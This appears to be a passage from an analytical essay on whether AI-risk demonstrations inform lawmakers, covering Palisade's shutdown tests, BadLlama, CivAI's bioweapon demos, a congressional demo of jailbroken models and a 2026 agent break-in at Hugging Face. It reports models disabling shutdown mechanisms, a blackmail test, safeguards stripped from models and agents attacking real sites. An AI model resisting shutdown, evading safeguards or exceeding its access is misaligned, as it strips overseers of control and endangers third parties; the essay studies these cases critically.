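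Palisade used better controls than the critique implies. o3's result rose from 7 to 79 when Palisade removed one sentence, a controlled comparison which shows that the sentence matters. But the first shutdown test lacked a version with no conflict, such as the one DeepMind ran by moving the shutdown to the end.

Summerfield and colleagues also suspect that much of the alarm comes from the story used in the test. A model told to recommend one dessert but also informed that another is better might waver in the same way without alarming anyone. This is a fair point about mechanism, and someone should run the dessert version. But people rely on off switches, so the same wavering matters more when it affects a shutdown.

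Summerfield and colleagues argue that anecdotes aren't good enough evidence, even when the worst case is so bad. One bad line call, they say, doesn't show whether a tennis player is cheating or made a mistake, and lowering the standard of evidence because the stakes are high invites groupthink. Palisade has partly conceded the point by describing work like its own as existence proofs. It says it is now building tools to vary prompts, environments and model versions systematically, and working with open-weight models whose reasoning it can read. Summerfield and colleagues recommend much the same.

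### Headlines and human-like wording

News coverage often went further than the experiments. The headline of Xataka On's *OpenAI Just Demonstrated That AI Systems No Longer Obey Unconditionally* wrongly credited the test to OpenAI. The article gave the correct figures, but it said that o3 "refused to shut itself down" in runs where nobody had told it to allow a shutdown. Specialists also overstated the results. In his newsletter *Import AI 414*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) carefully separated the two conditions, but he put the results under a line saying that increasingly smart systems "really want to preserve themselves", which the experiments could not show.

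Palisade isn't responsible for every headline, but it supplied some of the vocabulary. It wrote that models "sabotaged" the shutdown and "disobey" developers. A commenter complained that "sabotage" implies intent and suggested words such as "malfunction" or "bug". A team member replied that a wrong answer to a maths problem is an ordinary malfunction, whereas disabling a shutdown mechanism that nobody asked the model to touch is a much more specific failure. The reply is reasonable, though "interfered with" would have marked the same difference without suggesting a motive. The wording matters because it reaches people who will never see the prompts, including Representative Scott Perry, who cited the findings at a House hearing.

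Some critics object to how the media cover AI risk in general. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Techdirt contributor Nirit Weiss-Blatt (2026) accused a documentary of "giving disproportionate weight to baseless claims" by setting figures such as Eliezer Yudkowsky beside leading scientists. She was criticizing the film, not Palisade, and her charge would not easily apply to the shutdown result, because anyone can check the data behind it, even if people draw baseless conclusions from the result.

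### Three meanings of "sensationalist"

A critic who calls this work sensationalist may mean that the set-up is contrived, that the conclusion is overstated, or that the aim is to frighten people. The evidence for each of these claims is different.

The set-ups are contrived. Few people ask a model to do simple sums after warning it that the computer is about to shut down, and Gemini's reasoning suggests that models detect that the situation is unusual. Isolating a behaviour normally requires some artificiality, so this would be a poor reason to ignore the result. But the percentages can't be used to estimate how models behave in ordinary use.

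The charge of overstatement is fair of much of the coverage and a few of Palisade's own phrases, but not of the reported numbers or the central claim that some models sometimes disable a shutdown mechanism despite an instruction to allow it. In July 2025 Palisade also said plainly that the models of the time posed no significant threat. It ended the same write-up by warning that superintelligence built with present knowledge would put human survival at acute risk. That may be true, but the argument for it rests on forecasts about future systems, and the experiments with maths problems add only a little evidence.

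The charge that Palisade appeals to fear is the hardest to judge because it concerns motive. One critic on a forum for AI safety researchers described Palisade's method as altering an experiment until it looks scary and then publishing it. A Palisade employee replied that this was close but different in an important way. He said Palisade looks for results that current models can produce, that bear on a step in its argument about AI takeover, and that non-experts will find clear and emotionally striking. The first impression must also hold up under a closer look. He said he uses emotional impact as a proxy for evidence that changes how someone sees AI. The shutdown work came out of his request to colleagues for demos of instrumental convergence. He later said that the work didn't really demonstrate instrumental convergence, and that Palisade published it anyway because it was surprising.

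Ladish has moved further towards persuasion. By April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he had decided that there was plenty of research on how AI can evade human control and that the field now needed people to explain it to the public. Palisade also publishes less alarming results. In a 2025 study with RAND, it found that extra training on biological texts was unlikely to make a model a better laboratory assistant, although other methods probably would.

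The evidence shows that Palisade's staff choose what to investigate partly by how an audience will react, but not that they use fear in place of facts. Honest reporting of each experiment can't correct for that selection. Someone who sees only the published demos will see far more misbehaviour than someone who uses the models every day. Palisade selected for misbehaviour openly in its 2025 Misalignment Bounty, when it invited the public to submit reproducible cases of agents pursuing unintended goals. It received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine.

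## What happened when lawmakers saw demonstrations

Palisade wants its demonstrations to help officials understand AI better. The evidence on whether they do is mostly anecdotal, and the best-known cases involve demonstrations that other people staged. People who attended the same demonstration sometimes disagree about how it went.

### A senator's cloned voice

On 16 May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened a hearing on AI by playing a recorded speech in an imitation of his voice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was about to testify. O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* that software had learned the voice from Blumenthal's Senate floor speeches, and that ChatGPT had written the text after Blumenthal asked it how he would open the hearing. Blumenthal called the result impressive, then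 asked what would have happened if ChatGPT had endorsed Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership. He wanted the law to make companies test their systems and disclose known risks before release.

The recording of Senator Richard Blumenthal's cloned voice drew chuckles from the room, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Writes US Senator’s Opening Statement for AI Hearing* (2023). In *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, a public radio discussion from On the Media, the presenter Brooke Gladstone called the stunt "somewhat underwhelming" but granted that it showed how good AI had become. Blumenthal remembered a stronger reaction. He said at another hearing that July that the clone had "deeply frightened a lot of people", in remarks his office published as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

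Both versions may be true, since people can laugh at a trick and worry about it later, and Blumenthal had been hearing from voters at home in the meantime. But the reports from May are better evidence of how people in the room reacted, because Blumenthal had staged the demo and was arguing for legislation when he later described it.

The demo's one strength was that anybody who knew Blumenthal's voice could judge the imitation, but it also advertised the technology. Gladstone's guest, the *Washington Post* writer Will Oremus, thought the senators had treated Altman like an independent expert and focused on speculative dangers, while researchers who had warned early about bias in language models were not invited. Gladstone called the hearing one of the best AI marketing campaigns ever.

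After the voice-cloning demo, Blumenthal's concerns about AI extended beyond fraud. At a hearing in July, he talked about machines that resist being turned off, and he wanted a regulatory agency, licences for high-risk development and outside audits. He said the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced people's nightmares, so expert argument seems to have influenced him at least as much as the demo.

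The same goes for the legislation. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal shield that protects social media platforms. Blumenthal credited the idea to witnesses at two earlier hearings. The two senators also wrote a bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, which is close to what Blumenthal had asked for on the day of the clone demonstration. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that they were still pressing the Senate's leaders for a vote on that bill more than three years later.

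### The anthrax exchange

In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a closed-door forum with almost two dozen technology executives, campaigners and labour leaders, and most senators attended. According to Fortune (2023), Schumer hoped to pass a bipartisan AI law within a year and wanted the guests' advice on how to do it.

Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, told the meeting that he had asked engineers to test Meta's Llama 2. He said that after some prompting, the model had given a detailed guide to making weaponized anthrax. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that this sort of information was already available.

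Accounts of what happened next differ. Two senators told Insider that Zuckerberg had pointed to YouTube, and that Harris had replied that such guides do not come up there and that Llama 2's was more detailed anyway. One of the senators called the exchange one of the only moments in the session that made people take notice, because 24 of the 26 panellists had said the same thing over and over. Nobody pursued it, and the meeting went on to the next speaker.

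Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims* summarizes a less flattering version that Politico published later. In that version, Zuckerberg found the same information with a simple Google search and the audience burst out laughing. An unnamed official said that it "wasn't the slam dunk Harris thought it would be". Benzinga wrote its summary partly with an automated tool, so the details deserve some caution. The exchange could have both stood out and ended in laughter, but the two versions disagree about whether Zuckerberg looked anything up or only said that people could.

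Harris described a demonstration instead of giving one, so the senators did not see Llama 2's answer and could not check it. They had reason to doubt it. At Blumenthal's July hearing, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had testified that AI tools could fill in some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, but only "incompletely and unreliably", and Anthropic's models were better than Llama 2. If Llama 2 did give a correct recipe, the most likely explanation is that the recipe was easy to find, which was Zuckerberg's point. Harris's side could still argue that a model saves an attacker from piecing instructions together and guessing which sources to trust. But that is a claim about marginal risk, and settling it would require comparing what attackers could do with and without the model.

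Ladish believes Harris was talking about Palisade's work. He told Filan that Harris "mentioned the work" at the forum, and he considered the exchange the most interesting thing to come of the work in the Senate. If he is right, senators heard about BadLlama before the paper came out. He also conceded that the rebuttal was correct: "Yep, that's true, but can we talk about future systems?"

Because the example was about a present model, Zuckerberg could respond by talking about present models, and he had a good answer. He would have found it harder to say which future models Meta should not open-source. Senators could have asked him that, since he had said in his prepared speech that the company was not made up of "zealots" and did not open-source everything (Meta, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, 2023).

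### Models without safeguards

BadLlama did better in small meetings. Ladish's friends showed it to people in the Senate and the White House, and he says the typical response was "Wait, what?", followed by surprise at how little it cost to remove the safeguards. The demo could establish a simple fact the audience didn't know, and they didn't have to take a biology recipe on trust to learn it.

CivAI, a nonprofit founded in 2023, mainly holds such meetings. In late 2025 its co-founder Lucas Hansen showed a reporter an app that got two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to produce what looked like step-by-step instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax. Users could press a button to have the model explain any step further. According to TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*, CivAI had given about two dozen private demonstrations to lawmakers' offices,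 congressional committees and national security officials.

The other co-founder, Siddharth Hiregowdara, described a meeting with senior congressional national security staff. Two weeks earlier, an AI company's lobbyists had told them that guardrails prevented this kind of behaviour, and they were shocked to see a model do it anyway. If the meeting went as he says, it is the best case for demos in this record, because the staff could test a reassuring claim they had heard from an interested party.

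Staff members may also have left with a new mistaken belief, that the newest models would answer just as freely. The app didn't show this, because it used an older generation of models. Companies had since tightened the safeguards on their stronger models, which may have been the ones the lobbyists were talking about.

The staff also could not tell whether the recipes worked, and the TIME reporter admitted to the same problem. Hiregowdara said that independent biologists and virologists had found the steps "by and large correct", but Google said it could not verify research it had been unable to review, and Anthropic had found in its own trials that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was below its threshold for danger. On its website, CivAI calls its evidence "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand". A layperson using the app can confirm that the model answers, but not that the answer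 is right.

An expert presenter is in a stronger position. In spring 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a box of test tubes into the White House to brief officials. The tubes held ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and the recipe had come from a chatbot. Officials still had to rely on Casagrande's word, but he was qualified to judge the recipe.

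On 22 April 2026 the government held its own demonstration, at which a Department of Homeland Security counterterrorism research centre let House members question American and foreign AI models whose refusals had been disabled. The organisers hid the models' names. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reprints Politico's report of the session.

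The centre's researchers had also asked an ordinary model and an altered one to plan an attack on the America 250 celebration in Washington that would harm as many people as possible. The ordinary model refused, and the altered one gave steps. Comparing the two was a good choice because it showed that the alteration caused the model to comply, but it did not show how much the plan would help an attacker who already had a search engine and a map.

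Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, asked one of the models for ways to abduct a fellow lawmaker. He told reporters that it replied in less than three seconds, suggesting where to find members and the best places to act. The speed evidently impressed him, but it is little evidence that the advice was good, and members of Congress are not hard to find. Andy Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, made the more useful observation that most of the tools were easy to get off the shelf. August Pfluger called the demonstration "really scary".

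The effect may have lasted. Two months later, Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) relayed a Punchbowl News report that a demonstration had left a prominent House Republican "scared", and that this member thought most colleagues did not grasp what it meant. The headline mentions kidnapping a lawmaker, so this may well have been the April session. If so, the member drew much the same lesson that Ladish's friends had been teaching since 2023.

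### Lawmakers as presenters

Members of Congress sometimes bring up experiments themselves, without a briefing. In June 2025 Representative Scott Perry cited Palisade's shutdown findings at a House hearing. The same month Representative Neal Dunn asked Jack Clark of Anthropic about a test in which Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer, and whether an AI might use Dunn's bank details against him. Clark said no and argued for more testing and publication, but Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better."

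That exchange is fairly typical of how people outside the laboratory interpret contrived experiments. Dunn had the result right, and his unease was reasonable, but he applied a scenario that researchers had written directly to his own bank account. Clark had a few minutes to explain the difference, but his answer, that the company publishes its findings, didn't really explain it.

At the same hearing, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi gave a small demo in which Claude refused to write a blog post promoting eating disorders and DeepSeek's model helped. He used the contrast to argue for his bill to stop the government using DeepSeek. His objection was that the company stores data on Chinese servers, which had nothing to do with the blog post. The commentator Zvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, also wondered whether Krishnamoorthi knew that anyone can run an open model on their own machines,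 where the objection about Chinese servers does not apply.

Krishnamoorthi had opened with a film clip of a "rogue AI army", which he said was from *The Matrix*, though Zvi says it was not. He was also working on a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values. In the same hearing, members saw a real model misbehave and watched a fictional AI army, both in support of legislation. Ladish's case for demos rests on the difference between real and fictional examples, which a hurried presenter can easily blur.

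### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The target was a real company, and nobody had arranged the break-in for an audience.

Congress responded quickly at first. According to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026), House members had a bill by 23 July that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. On 3 August Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the senior Democrat on his subcommittee, announced that they had written to Altman asking for a briefing. MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026) reports that they wanted to know how the models had got round the safeguards and why OpenAI had not noticed sooner.

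Ogles had attended the April demonstration, where he talked about the wrong person getting hold of the tools. After the break-in, he could question a specific company about specific failures. Real incidents give Congress someone to hold responsible, which even a very good demonstration seldom does. It is unclear whether the demonstration made Ogles quicker to act in August. As chairman of the cybersecurity subcommittee, he would probably have written the letter anyway.

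The first burst of activity had faded by early September. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that politicians were busy with other things, despite news of a second incident in which OpenAI agents had taken over a German website. Interest revived within days of public warnings by Anthropic and OpenAI employees that AI could end humanity. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". Three senators, including the Republican leader John Thune, were negotiating a safety bill. According to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, people familiar with the talks said that an Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely motivated the bill.

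This complicates the idea that officials need to see AI do something. The insiders gave no demo. They offered only their word and, in one case, a resignation, a sacrifice that showed sincerity. But rogue agents had been in the news all summer, and the same warnings might have had little effect a year earlier. Hawley and Blumenthal credited the incidents, writing to the Senate's leaders that the attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do.

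The remaining doubts were mostly about matters other than what agents can do. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would take no action before the November election, and said that Congress should not smother innovation. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. A demonstration might conceivably change Trump's mind, but Johnson's objection is that regulation could harm innovation, and he would learn nothing about that from watching an agent break into a computer.

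On 30 September Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on rogue AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, used the Hugging Face attack in his testimony much as Ladish wants to use demos. He said in Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, that the attack involved a swarm of about a thousand agents, and that companies that automate their research will have swarms hundreds of times larger. The comparison is easy to grasp, and the attack had already shown that such agents could do harm, but any claim about how a much larger swarm would behave is still a forecast.

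Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, testified the same day that AI abilities were outpacing the means of controlling them. In Hobbhahn (2026), *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, he cites a task in which Claude had to speed up the code for training a small model. Claude achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025 and a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. Ladish had asked for this comparison between model generations.

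### Fear, knowledge and votes

None of these audiences had a comparison group. Nobody gave half the House members in April a one-page explanation that people can switch off a model's refusals, instead of the demonstration, and compared how well each half understood it. The members' alarm could therefore have come from the interactive models or from the news that such models exist.

The people who describe a demonstration's effect often have a stake in it, too. Blumenthal described the effect of his own clone, Ladish the effect of BadLlama and Hiregowdara the effect of CivAI's app. In Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition*, the organisers said they were "confident" that their exhibition would help motivate legislation. The 2023 forum, described mostly by onlookers, has the least flattering record. Reporters add to the problem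 by quoting people who say something striking and rarely mentioning members who were bored or already knew the material.

Success is also hard to define. CivAI has given more than a hundred briefings, and Pluribus News lists staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, state lawmakers and a Texas House committee among the audiences. This shows only that CivAI has access to officials. An official may be frightened by a demo without learning anything, or may learn a great deal and still vote against a bill for good reasons. Demos might well cause more alarm than written briefings but teach facts less effectively, so a study would have to measure alarm and learning separately.

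The meeting that Hiregowdara described suggests three questions to ask staff before and after a demo, and again some weeks later: which models they think will give weapons instructions, whether they think the newest ones will, and how sure they are that the instructions work. A good demo would correct staff who underestimated how many models give such instructions, without leading them to believe more than the evidence supports about the newest models or whether the instructions work.
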